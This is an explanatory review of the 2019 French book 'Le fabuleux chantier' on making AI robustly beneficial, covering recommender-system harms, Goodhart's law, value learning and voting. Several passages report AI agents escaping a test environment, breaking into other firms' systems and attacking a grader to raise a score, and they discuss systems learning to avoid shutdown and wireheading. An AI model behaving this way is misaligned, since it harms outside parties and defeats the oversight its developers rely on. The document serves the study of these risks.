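# Le fabuleux chantier (2019), a French book on making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial

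## What is the book, and why does it call the problem urgent?

*Le fabuleux chantier* (2019) is a 296-page French book for general readers about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its authors, Lê Nguyên Hoang and El Mahdi El Mhamdi, were both at EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, when EDP Sciences published it. The subtitle, *Rendre l'intelligence artificielle robustement bénéfique*, means "making artificial intelligence robustly beneficial", and a *chantier* is a building site, or any big job still under way. The authors first wanted "AI kills" in the title but dropped the phrase after early readers objected.

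Hoang is a mathematician who earned a doctorate in Montreal, did research at MIT and joined EPFL in 2016 as a science communicator. By 2020 Hoang's YouTube channel, Science4All, had over 165,000 subscribers, according to AMLD, a machine-learning conference at EPFL. El Mhamdi had just finished a doctorate in a laboratory for distributed computing, the study of systems that run on many machines at once, according to EPFL's *In a new book, IC scientists draft a roadmap for beneficial AI*. Before the manuscript was final, El Mhamdi and Hoang posted a chapter-by-chapter outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out how to do the most good. They wrote that they hoped to reach anyone intrigued by AI, with no background required, as well as technical readers who wanted an overview of AI safety. They expected Science4All's audience to be the core readership.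 The book's publisher, EDP Sciences, mostly publishes textbooks, but it had already published Hoang's popular book on Bayesianism, the view that people should hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them in light of evidence.

The book defends three theses: making AI beneficial is urgent, it is also a huge challenge, and people with all sorts of talents should therefore get the best possible conditions for helping. The authors say the book's real goal is to defend the third thesis, and they want help from psychologists, jurists, investors and managers as well as mathematicians. That thesis also depends on the premise that more people would make progress. Much of the book's technical half supports this premise by describing research problems that the authors think too few people are working on.

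After an opening chapter, chapters 2 to 6 argue that the problem is urgent, covering the influence of existing AI, its side effects, the role of information in societies, the obstacles to slowing AI down and the prospect of human-level AI. Chapters 7 to 10 discuss the problem's difficulty, covering competition between developers, control over a running system, the basics of machine learning and the choice of an objective. Chapters 11 to 15 present a roadmap. It starts with data quality, then covers voting among people who disagree and the gap between what people want and what they would want on reflection, and ends with AIs that tamper with their own rewards and systems that run across many machines. Chapter 16 proposes a moral philosophy that borrows from computer science, and chapter 17 suggests what readers can do.

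*Alignment* means making the objective that an AI pursues reflect what people value. A *recommender system* is an algorithm that chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees. An AI is *robustly beneficial* if it still does good when its data are false, when its makers have stated its goals imperfectly, when parts of it fail or when people attack it. In *A Roadmap for End-to-End Robust Alignment* (2018), Hoang explains why robustness matters. An algorithm that is right 99.9999% of the time still errs once in a million decisions, which means thousands of errors a day if it makes billions of decisions a day. Attackers can raise that number by finding inputs on which it fails and sending only those.

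### The recommender systems of 2019

The case for urgency starts with software that people were already using. El Mhamdi told EPFL that while people worry about an AI that nobody can switch off, millions already cannot turn off their smartphones because the algorithms in their apps learn how to keep them attached.

In chapter 2, the authors claim that the most powerful AIs of the day were probably the recommender systems of Facebook and YouTube. Their main argument is the scale of these systems. People watched over 1 billion hours of YouTube a day, or half an hour for each of 2 billion users. They viewed more videos on YouTube than they made searches on Google. The authors write that 70% of those views came from YouTube's recommendations.

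The first figure comes from YouTube itself. In *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow (2017) announced that viewers had reached a billion hours a day during 2016. Hoang and El Mhamdi give the 70% as a share of views, but it was originally a share of watch time. It goes back to a remark by Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, at a trade show in January 2018. Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own* (2018) and CBS News' *CES* (2018) both report it as a share of watch time, though CBS News has Mohan putting it at more than 75%. The two measures can differ because long videos count for more in watch time than in views.

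That slip matters less than the limits of both numbers. Mohan's figure measures how people reached the videos they watched, not what they would have watched if YouTube had recommended something else, or nothing. Some would have searched for the same video, and others would have found a different one on the same subject or stopped watching. The authors use the figure as a measure of influence, and Hoang does so explicitly in *Science Communication Desperately Needs More Aligned Recommendation Algorithms* (2020). Hoang estimates there that if YouTube recommended good science videos twice as often, their reach would rise by about 70%. This assumes that the share for the whole platform also applies to science videos, and that people would accept the added recommendations as readily as the old ones. Hoang calls the estimate a first approximation and admits that knock-on effects could make the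 true figure higher or lower. Even a fraction of that increase would be a great deal of influence for one algorithm.

Goodrow explains that YouTube had switched from judging videos by views to judging them by time watched, as a better sign that viewers enjoyed them. Le fabuleux chantier objects that a system that learns to hold attention will promote whatever holds attention, even if its builders want none of the consequences. Chapter 3 lists side effects including filter bubbles (feeds that show people mostly what they already believe), polarisation, addiction, junk news and "pandemics of anger". The authors then go much further and argue that AI "(already) kills", by which they mean that people die as an unintended side effect of maximising attention. Their two examples are the spread of anti-vaccination content and the stigmatisation of minorities in Myanmar.

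Le fabuleux chantier gives two reasons to expect the present harm to grow. It argues in chapter 4 that writing, printing and most well-paid modern jobs are ways of handling information, so tools that process information as cheaply as AI does will upend societies. In chapter 5 it argues that nobody can slow the technology down much, because people have financial and political reasons to build it, and a moral reason too, since it could do good in medicine or energy. That leaves steering it, starting with the most influential systems. Hoang told EPFL that each day without an ethical framework for these algorithms is another day on which people see the harmful content.

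### Whether recommendations have killed

Anti-vaccination content has the simpler causal chain of the two cases. An algorithm recommends videos against vaccines, some viewers come to distrust them, fewer people get vaccinated, and a disease returns. In the roadmap, Hoang says YouTube might suggest billions of such videos and set off deadly outbreaks. Saying that this has happened requires a number for each step.

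Hoang once worked through such a chain for a video with the opposite message. In March 2020, 39 French science YouTubers jointly released a film urging people to keep their distance from one another because of COVID-19. It drew half a million views, and Hoang estimated that it might have saved around ten lives. He assumed that half the population and 80% of the viewers were already being careful, that care cut the number of people each patient infects from 2 to 0.8, and that the film won over half of the careless viewers. He then simulated eight weeks of the epidemic. Hoang told readers to take the result with "a huge grain of salt" because it depends heavily on the assumptions.

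Estimating a death toll for anti-vaccination recommendations would require the same kind of guesses, plus a guess at how many of the views would have happened without the recommendations. In the science communication article, Hoang cites a model by Johnson and colleagues which predicts that anti-vaccination opinions will dominate social media within a decade. The model forecasts opinion rather than deaths, and it does not separate the effect of ranking from that of people sharing content unprompted. The harm is plausible and could be large, but this evidence does not establish a number of deaths.

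Myanmar is the graver case. From August 2017 the country's security forces killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. In March 2018 Marzuki Darusman, who chaired the United Nations fact-finding mission, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role", according to Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018). The mission's report to the United Nations Human Rights Council later that year was more cautious, calling the role of social media "significant". It described Facebook as a useful instrument for spreading hate in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission asked for an independent and thorough examination of how far Facebook posts had led to violence, and regretted that the company could not supply data on hate speech for Myanmar alone.

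The investigators one would most naturally cite for the book's claim treated its central causal question as open. In the mission's longer account, however, they tied particular viral posts to particular outbreaks of violence, and they had no doubt that hate speech, on Facebook and elsewhere, made people more receptive to calls for violence.

Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had been "too slow to act" and removed 18 accounts and 52 pages. Irving (2018), in *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'*, doubted that removals would be enough while the company's algorithms were promoting hateful posts. The book's argument depends on the algorithms' role. If Facebook had shown posts in chronological order and merely failed to delete the hateful ones, that would have been a grave failure of moderation, but hardly a case of AI killing through the pursuit of attention.

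The fullest argument that ranking did matter came three years after the book, in Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022). Amnesty concludes that the algorithms of Meta, Facebook's parent company, "proactively amplified" content that incited violence against the Rohingya, and that the company substantially contributed to the abuses. Some of the evidence comes from internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked. In 2016, before the massacres, Meta's researchers wrote about extremism that "[o]ur recommendation systems grow the problem". In 2019 an employee cited compelling evidence that features such as recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on the platform.

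Amnesty also reports a case that illustrates the mechanism the book describes. Facebook had supported a peace campaign in Myanmar by releasing stickers that users could post under hateful messages to counter them. Activists noticed that the ranking algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people were enjoying the post, and so showed the post to more people.

The internal research that Amnesty quotes is about Facebook in general. It supports the claim that ranking spread hateful posts more widely, but it does not show how many people in Rakhine State, where the massacres took place, would have survived if Facebook had ranked posts differently. Amnesty's conclusion is also about responsibility under human rights standards, and a company can bear that responsibility for contributing to a harm that others carried out. When Amnesty asked what Meta had done before 2017 to keep its algorithms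 from amplifying hatred, the company declined to answer, citing litigation.

A second UN body, which collects evidence for prosecutions, complicated the story further when it examined 43 Facebook pages that Meta had removed in 2018. IIMM's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) identifies them as a single network with clear ties to the Myanmar military. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and the same material would appear on several of them within minutes. Between July and December 2017 they carried thousands of posts that met the investigators' definition of hate speech. The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024) quotes the investigators' description of a clandestine network that could reach millions.

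These findings are compatible with Amnesty's, since a ranking algorithm can bring propaganda to an audience. But they make "AI kills" a strange summary, because an army deliberately wrote much of the propaganda and did much of the killing. The fact-finding mission found that the army's soldiers acted under a single effective command and that the operations showed signs of advance planning. Ranking can hardly explain those orders, but it could have made civilians readier to join in or the public readier to approve, and some deaths may well have followed from that. Hate speech also appears outside ranked feeds. Human Rights Myanmar monitored three platforms from August 2025 to July 2026 and logged 301 hate posts on Telegram, where people mostly read channels they have chosen to follow, and 232 on Facebook. These counts include only what its monitors found and don't measure how common such posts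 are.

### What happens when researchers change the feed

Investigations after the fact cannot test what would have happened in 2017 with a different algorithm. Experiments can at least compare feeds, and the results of two large ones in the United States seem at first to conflict.

For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 election to study more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, some of these users saw the newest posts first instead of the usual ranked feed. They spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more untrustworthy content on both platforms. Their political attitudes barely changed, and the researchers found no significant change in polarisation, measured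 by either positions on issues or dislike of the other party.

For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 campaign and reordered their feeds for ten days without the company's help. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and the researchers moved these up for some participants and down for others. Participants' feelings towards the other party shifted by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, becoming colder among those who saw more of these posts and warmer among those who saw fewer.

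The results are more compatible than they seem. A newest-first feed drops ranking altogether, which removes some bad content but lets in more of another kind, so the effects may cancel out. Changing how much of one kind of post people see avoids that problem. Together, the studies suggest that what a feed promotes can alter how people feel about their opponents, but they don't support the idea that switching off the algorithm would by itself calm a country down. This lends some support to the book's practical proposal, which is to give recommender systems better objectives rather than abolish them.

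The two experiments are much less useful for judging the claim that AI already kills. Both measured attitudes over days or months in a country with many rival sources of news, while everyone around the participants kept their ordinary feeds. Neither could detect what years of exposure do to a whole society, and Myanmar in 2017 had one dominant platform and an army intent on violence. So neither the null result in the first study nor the shift of 2 points in the second shows whether Facebook contributed to the killing in Myanmar. The book's cases give good reason to worry that recommender systems can do serious damage, but its flat statement that AI already kills goes beyond what anyone has shown.

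### A one per cent chance of human-level AI

In Chapter 6, the authors argued that an AI with human-level abilities would have far larger side effects than a video recommender. Drawing on surveys of experts, the track record of experts' predictions and some theoretical considerations, they concluded that the probability of such an AI by 2025 was at least 1%. They called this estimate very conservative and thought that even 1% was ample reason to be extremely worried.

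The reasoning is the same as for insuring a house against fire, where a small chance of a large enough loss justifies spending money now. The argument for urgency needs a little more than the 1%, because the arrival of human-level AI is not in itself a catastrophe. There must also be some chance that its arrival would go badly, and some reason to think that work begun in 2019 would improve the odds. Chapters 7 to 15 address both. The authors do not rest their thesis on this chapter, and they say that a reader who thinks human-level AI is impossible can still accept that the problem is urgent because of the systems already in use.

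Avis d'experts' *How to make artificial intelligence work for you* (2020), a Swiss listing for an April 2020 broadcast, presented the book with less caution. It describes the "superintelligence" that AI will "doubtless soon become" as a major issue for the authors, and "doubtless soon" implies a probability far above one in a hundred.

The year 2025 ended without an AI that could do the full range of human intellectual work, but this tells us almost nothing about the estimate of "at least" 1% in Le fabuleux chantier. The outcome favours a forecaster who said 1% over one who said 10% by a factor of only 1.1, because the first gave it a 99% chance and the second gave it 90%. It favours a sceptic who said one in ten thousand over the 1% forecaster by a factor of about 1.01. We would have learned more if human-level AI had arrived. That would have favoured the 1% forecaster over the sceptic by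 a factor of 100, and the 10% forecaster over the 1% forecaster by a factor of ten. Checking whether a person's 1% estimates are any good requires hundreds of them, of which about one in a hundred should come true. And because the book said "at least" 1%, even a much higher true probability would have been consistent with its estimate.

Extending the 1% estimate to later years is a better test of whether it was conservative. Spread evenly over the six years from 2020 to 2025, 1% is about 0.17% a year, and at that rate the chance of human-level AI by 2050 would be only about 5%. Few people close to the technology would now give such a low estimate. By late 2026, AI systems were doing professional-level work in software and mathematics, with less consistent results in other fields, and some of the field's leading researchers expected human-level AI within two or three years.

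## Why does the book think a powerful AI is hard to make safe?

El Mhamdi and Hoang doubt that building AI more slowly or keeping a way to turn it off would do much good, so they focus on the objective the system pursues. Most of their argument that AI is hard to make safe concerns how easily an objective can go wrong.

### Slowing down

In chapter 7 the authors argue that competition between developers limits the safety measures anyone can demand of them. Hoang explains in the roadmap that a safety measure is useful only if all the most powerful systems are subject to it, and developers may not adopt one that greatly reduces performance. A useful measure therefore has to reduce performance very little. Suppose a video platform accepts a limit on how its recommender learns, and becomes worse at keeping viewers as a result. Some of them leave for a rival without the limit, and the most influential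 recommender is again an unsafe one.

*Le fabuleux chantier* also discusses ways to make the race less intense. It suggests that a monopoly can plan further ahead and has better incentives to invest in safety. That may be true, although YouTube's dominance of online video did not stop it from optimising for attention.

By 2026 many people inside the leading AI companies wanted a way to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 of their employees signed, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explained that they wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary. The signatories also wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face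 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks losing to the rest.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further that September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published two months later, outlined a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

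Anthropic's first steps were small. It delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks and promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable for 14 days after training it. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap as a sign of the pressure on the company. Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

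All this fits the book's account of competition fairly well, since a company whose chief executive thinks the danger is severe adopted about a fifth of the wait he recommended. It fits less well with the book's description of the race as inevitable, because the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma depends on the payoffs, and laws can change those. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) likewise argues against the whole industry that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, that regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others, and that the companies should not set their own pace.

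Hoang's premise is that a safety measure must cover all the most powerful systems. For that to happen, either the measure must be so easy to adopt that everyone does so voluntarily, or a law must require it. The book relies mainly on voluntary adoption. That was reasonable in 2019, given Amodei's argument that even in 2023 AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangerous behaviour of later ones, so extra time would have helped little. By 2026 a legal requirement had much more support, but a national law would not end the race between countries, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down would let China take the lead.

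### The off switch

In chapter 8, the authors argue that switching off YouTube's recommender would be hard because it would require persuading a large part of YouTube's board. They add that an off switch may itself be a flaw, since a hacker could use it, as could a tired, drunk or blackmailed engineer. Security engineers try to avoid such "backdoors" in software, and the authors conclude that AIs should be safe *despite* humans.

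These are separate arguments, and neither rules out a switch. The board members who could stop the system also profit from it, which is a reason to give a regulator that power too. Sabotage is a real risk, but a company can reduce it by requiring several people to agree before the switch works. The right design also depends on how much harm a wrongful stop would do. Two billion people could go an evening without video recommendations, but a hospital might not be able to function without the software that runs its ventilators.

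Another difficulty is that a system that learns from rewards receives none while it is off, so it may learn to avoid being stopped. Researchers have tried to make such systems *interruptible* by changing how they learn, so that interruptions don't affect what they learn and they have no reason to resist or seek being switched off. In 2017 El Mhamdi and three colleagues published a method for groups of systems that learn side by side, where stopping one can change what the others experience. Hoang cites their paper among the proposals that might be too costly for developers to adopt.

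That drawback has to be weighed against the risk of having no way to intervene. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of a locked test environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. So developers can stop a training run when they are alarmed enough, though not necessarily a product with two billion users. The authors are right that a switch is a poor substitute for a safe system, but it could still be useful alongside other safety measures.

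### Learning from rewards

Chapter 9 introduces *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm learns to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. The authors expect the most influential AIs, present and future, to rely on it or something similar. At each step t, the algorithm observes the state of the world, s_t, and takes an action, a_t. The world moves to a new state, s_{t+1}, partly because of the action, and the algorithm receives a reward, R_{t+1}. For a recommender system, the state could be what a person has watched so far, the action could be suggesting the next video, and the reward could be the number of minutes the person then watches.

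The algorithm tries to maximise the expected value of a discounted sum of rewards:

R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward that arrives ten steps after the first counts for about 35% of its full value; if γ is 0.99, it counts for about 90%. With a high γ, a recommender can gain by suggesting a video that brings little reward now but makes the viewer come back tomorrow, so it can form habits in people even if nobody programmed it to.

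To find out which actions bring reward, the algorithm must also try some whose results it does not know. The authors call this danger *unsafe exploration*. For example, a recommender may have to show a video to vulnerable viewers to learn that it harms them. Hoang suggests that the system simulate many likely scenarios before it acts, which helps to the extent that the simulation is accurate.

Everything then depends on the reward, the subject of chapter 10. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Hoang takes the term from a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. In that paper's example, a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess can disable its own vision.

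In a recent and more serious case, agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment. According to Axios, they got online and broke into the systems of at least two other firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. The test was meant to measure their skill, but the agents pursued the score itself by any available route. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that reward hacking is no longer confined to toy examples, though they don't establish how often current models do it.

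*Le fabuleux chantier* presents the *orthogonality thesis*, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If so, even a very intelligent system that understands what its makers meant does not, by that understanding alone, have a reason to do it. A recommender that understood people superbly could use that understanding to teach them mathematics or to keep them watching until three in the morning. A philosopher who thinks that moral truths motivate anyone who grasps them will disagree. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it leaves open which goals training tends to produce. A system that learned from human writing might well pick up some human values.

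*Instrumental convergence*, also Bostrom's idea, is the claim that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different final goals. The OpenAI agents needed internet access to raise a test score, but they would have needed it just as much to make money or spread a political message. Staying switched on is another such step, because in the sum above every reward after a shutdown is zero. Amodei says that agents in the incident sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. Under the theory, we should expect this if the agents were pursuing a shared goal, because survival matters to such a system only as a means to that goal.

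*Le fabuleux chantier* concludes that alignment is nearly a necessary and sufficient condition for making a powerful AI robustly beneficial. It is only nearly so because a system with a perfect objective could still do harm while exploring. The greater doubt is whether a system can be fully aligned, since the objective that developers write down only ever approximates what people value.

### How good does a measure have to be?

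When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Five years after the book appeared, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when the law holds. Their model is

M = G + ξ

where G is how good an option really is, M is its measured score and ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the error. An option might be a candidate recommendation algorithm, with M its watch time in tests and G the good it does to viewers. Now someone ranks all the options by M and keeps only the top fraction. How well does M still track G among those that remain?

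El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak and a strong form of Goodhart's law. In the *weak* form, the correlation between the measure M and the goal G falls to about zero among the top options, so selecting harder on M is useless. In the *strong* form, the correlation becomes negative, so selecting harder does harm. Which form applies depends mainly on how the tail of the error ξ (how often very large errors occur) compares with the tail of G.

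In normal distributions (bell curves), very large errors are extremely rare. If M and G follow such distributions and correlate at 0.9 over all the options, they correlate at only about 0.54 within the top 1% by M. The top options all have similar scores, so errors account for more of the differences between them. For the same reason, an entrance exam predicts less about the students who got in than about everyone who applied.

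Despite that drop, selecting by M still improves G a lot. The top 1% by M are on average 2.4 standard deviations better than the average option in terms of G, while choosing the top 1% by G would achieve only 2.7. If we keep one option in ten thousand, the correlation falls further, to about 0.43, but the average G of those options rises to about 3.6 standard deviations. The correlation eventually goes to zero, but extremely slowly, and G keeps improving. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a very weak Goodhart's law.

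With heavy-tailed errors, by contrast, a higher score can be a sign of a worse option among those that pass a cutoff. Suppose G is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and ξ follows a power law, in which the probability density of an error of size x is proportional to x^−β. With β = 3.5, errors above any given size in the tail are only about six times as common as errors above twice that size. If we keep only the options that score at least 3, a worthless option (G = 0) needs an error of at least 3 to pass, and a perfect one (G = 1) needs an error of at least 2. Under this power law, errors above a threshold exceed it by two thirds of its value on average, so the worthless options that pass score 5 on average, while the perfect ones score about 4.3.

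The "harm" here is that too much selection destroys the benefit of the earlier selection. In this example, the average G rises at first, then falls sharply, and ends up where it would have been with no selection. As long as the errors are independent of G, the survivors are never worse on average than options chosen at random, because a better option needs less luck to pass and so never has a lower chance of passing than a worse one.

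El-Mhamdi and Hoang use such results to warn that if M and G have an overall correlation of ρ, selecting a fraction of the options smaller than about √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counter-productive. That limit is roughly half of the options for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. With normally distributed errors, however, their rough limit for ρ = 0.99 is about one option in 50 billion.

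The warning rests on a calculation for a goal with an upper limit and very small errors, so it should not be taken as a general law. At ρ = 0.9 the errors are not very small. When the authors also gave G a power-law tail, thinner than that of ξ, the correlation turned negative only at around one option in four million, whereas under the rule they would have stopped at one in 256. If G has the heavier tail, M remains an excellent guide however hard one selects. The rule makes most sense as advice for people who have no idea how large their errors can get, and many people who optimise things are in that position.

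A more serious limitation is the assumption that M's errors are independent of G. Watch time probably overstates the value of addictive videos much more than that of dull ones, so its errors depend on G. The authors show that, with the right kind of dependence, maximising M can make G infinitely bad. They also simulated a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the recommender has already shown, and a test that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the test score and the true score had a correlation of 0.8, but the algorithm with the highest test score had a true score of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best algorithm. They do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a test can correlate well with the true score and still select a very bad algorithm.

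Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. This changes little when the distributions are normal. If G varies more than the error ξ, G still rises without limit as M does, even though the correlation between them goes to zero. They call this case "benign". They then study one heavy-tailed example in which large errors tend to occur where G is small. In that example, maximising M drives G down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail, which is the reverse of what the earlier work would suggest.

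Majka and El-Mhamdi reserve "strong" for cases in which the expected value of G goes to its minimum, so the power-law example with independent errors is strong by the 2024 definition but only weak by theirs. Both papers leave the practical question open, since nobody yet knows how heavy the tails are in real systems. The book's argument needs only the weaker point that a good correlation in testing is weak evidence that a measure is safe to maximise.

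### When the AI can reach its own reward

The problems described so far involve a flawed measure that the AI cannot alter. In *wireheading*, the subject of chapter 14, an AI tampers with the mechanism that computes its reward instead of doing the task. The authors compare this to people taking drugs. A recommender rewarded according to a survey of viewers' well-being, for instance, could increase its reward by corrupting the survey data. According to Amodei, the OpenAI agents tried something similar when they attempted to hack into the "grader", the program that scored them.

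El Mhamdi and Hoang argue that an AI's rewards should give it an incentive to protect and even improve the reward mechanism, rather than simply being the rewards we want it to maximise. They consider designing such rewards perhaps the most critical and most neglected problem in making AI robustly beneficial. Protecting the mechanism is not enough, because its first version will surely have flaws and, by Goodhart's law, a powerful optimiser can turn a slight flaw into a disaster.

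Hoang sketches how this might work. The AI would receive more reward when the data behind its reward were more reliable, and less when parts of the mechanism reported uncertainty about their results. It would then lose reward by breaking a sensor and gain reward by repairing one. The designers would have to limit these bonuses, or the AI might use resources to improve its data when it should be using them to do good. Hoang also wonders whether techniques from theoretical computer science could make the AI prove that it had behaved correctly, but says it is unclear how.

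Hoang acknowledges that this is a research direction and not yet a method. It requires estimating how well each part of the reward mechanism is performing, which he calls an open problem. The problem is hard because the AI could exploit any such estimate too. If a system loses reward whenever its model of the world indicates uncertainty, it can collect better evidence or make the model indicate false confidence, and the second is likely to be easier.

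The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the authors' doubts about the off switch. They are wary of letting people stop the system, yet they want it to revise the mechanism that determines its rewards. If one of those revisions went wrong, people would need a way to intervene, and a switch is the most obvious one.

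## How does the book propose to give AI better goals?

An AI that protects its reward mechanism still needs a good reward, and chapters 11 to 16 of *Le fabuleux chantier* discuss how to give it one. El Mhamdi and Hoang's outline states the positions these chapters take but explains little about how the proposals would work. The best guide to that is the roadmap Hoang wrote in 2018 and revised in February 2020, after the book came out. He warns that it is probably "full of gaps and false good ideas". The Robustly Beneficial Wiki, which El Mhamdi and Hoang edit with colleagues, presents the roadmap under the heading "How to solve AI ethics (hopefully)".

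### Five jobs and one video

Hoang divides an aligned AI into five algorithms with human names. Erin collects data, Dave infers what the world is probably like, Charlie scores how desirable each possible world is, Bob turns the scores into rewards, and Alice acts to earn them. A real system could merge some of these jobs, but Hoang separates them so that researchers can work on each one independently.

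Suppose a video recommender has to decide whether to promote a video claiming that a new vaccine does young people more harm than good. Erin gathers trial results, hospital records and viewers' comments. Some of this data will be wrong by accident, and some may be *poisoned*, meaning someone planted it to change what the system learns. Chapter 11 covers these problems and how to protect the privacy of the people the data describe. Hoang suggests cryptographic signatures, which let Erin check who produced a record, though a signed record can still be false.

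Dave therefore has to consider several explanations of the same data, including the explanation that somebody faked them. Hoang uses Bayes' rule, where T is a theory and D is the data:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Suppose Dave starts with a 5% probability that the video is right. Then thousands of comments arrive from people who say the vaccine injured them. Such a wave has an 80% chance of appearing if the video is right. If Dave trusts all the comments, he might give the wave only a 2% chance of appearing if the video is wrong, and the probability that the video is right then rises to 68%. If he allows for organised campaigns and replaces that 2% with 40%, the probability rises only to about 10%.

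Charlie now scores the outcomes. A world in which the video spreads and is right scores +20, one in which it spreads and is wrong scores −10, and one in which it does not spread scores 0. Promoting the video is then worth about +10 if Dave was credulous and about −7 if he was wary. These numbers are invented, but they show why the authors put data before values. A campaign of fake comments reverses the decision even though the values are the same in both cases.

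Bob turns Charlie's expected score into Alice's reward, adjusted to discourage wireheading. Alice then promotes the video or leaves it alone, and she should ask for help when she is very unsure.

### Learning scores from choices

Charlie's scores have to come from people. *Value learning* means inferring from data how desirable people find different outcomes, and one method that Hoang proposes is to ask people to compare two options at a time. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. If θ_i and θ_j are a person's scores for options i and j, the probability that the person chooses i is

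P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

If two options have equal scores, the person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scored option is 73% if the gap is 1 and 88% if the gap is 2. The algorithm finds the scores that best explain a person's choices, so it works even when people are inconsistent. If someone prefers a careful explainer to the alarming vaccine video in 73 of 100 comparisons of that kind, the gap is about 1. Only gaps matter, because adding 5 to all of a person's scores doesn't change the predicted choices.

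Nobody can compare every pair of videos on a large platform, so Hoang proposes describing each video by a list of features and learning how much weight each person gives to each feature. These weights can then be used to predict a person's preferences among videos they have never seen. Another method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, assumes that people act to get rewards and infers those rewards from their behaviour. It needs no questionnaires, but it will infer that someone who watches videos until three in the morning values doing so.

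Comparing videos takes people more effort than rating them, but ratings often bunch up at the top of the scale, where telling videos apart matters most for recommendations. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods by treating a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of middling quality. For the same amount of human effort, the combination did better than either method alone when the order of the best items mattered most and the system chose which of them to compare. The tests used synthetic data, so the result may not hold as well with real people.

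### Combining people who disagree

Deciding what a platform should show to everyone requires more than one person's scores. *Social choice* is the theory of combining the preferences of people who disagree into one decision, and in chapter 12 the authors recommend it as a way to reach agreement in a limited time. Hoang favours *majority judgment*, in which each person scores an option and the group's score is usually the median. If three people score a video 2, 3 and 9, the mean is about 4.7 and the median is 3. If the third person raises the 9 to 100, the mean rises to 35 but the median stays at 3, so that person gains nothing by exaggerating.

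Arrow's theorem limits voting methods that use only rankings. Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no such method can simultaneously handle every set of rankings, follow any unanimous preference, order two options only by how people order those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. The problem appears when three voters rank three videos A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so there is no majority favourite. Hoang responds that we should not demand too much of any voting method.

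Majority judgment avoids the theorem because it uses scores as well as order. But it then needs a 5 from one person to mean the same as a 5 from another, and people's choices don't guarantee this. If the person who gave the 2 is a harsh marker whose 2 corresponds to a 5 on the others' scale, the scores become 3, 5 and 9, and the median rises from 3 to 5. So the median protects well against exaggeration but much less against mismatched scales. Bradley-Terry scores don't remove the problem, because their unit is based on how consistently a person chooses, and a hesitant person may care just as much as a decisive one. Hoang says this problem needs more work.

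Another obstacle is the number of options. A moderation algorithm with 30 on-off settings has over a billion possible versions, more than any voter can score. Hoang therefore likes *virtual democracy*, in which an algorithm learns a model of each voter and the models vote. Researchers have tried this for allocating donated food, and participants could inspect and question the results.

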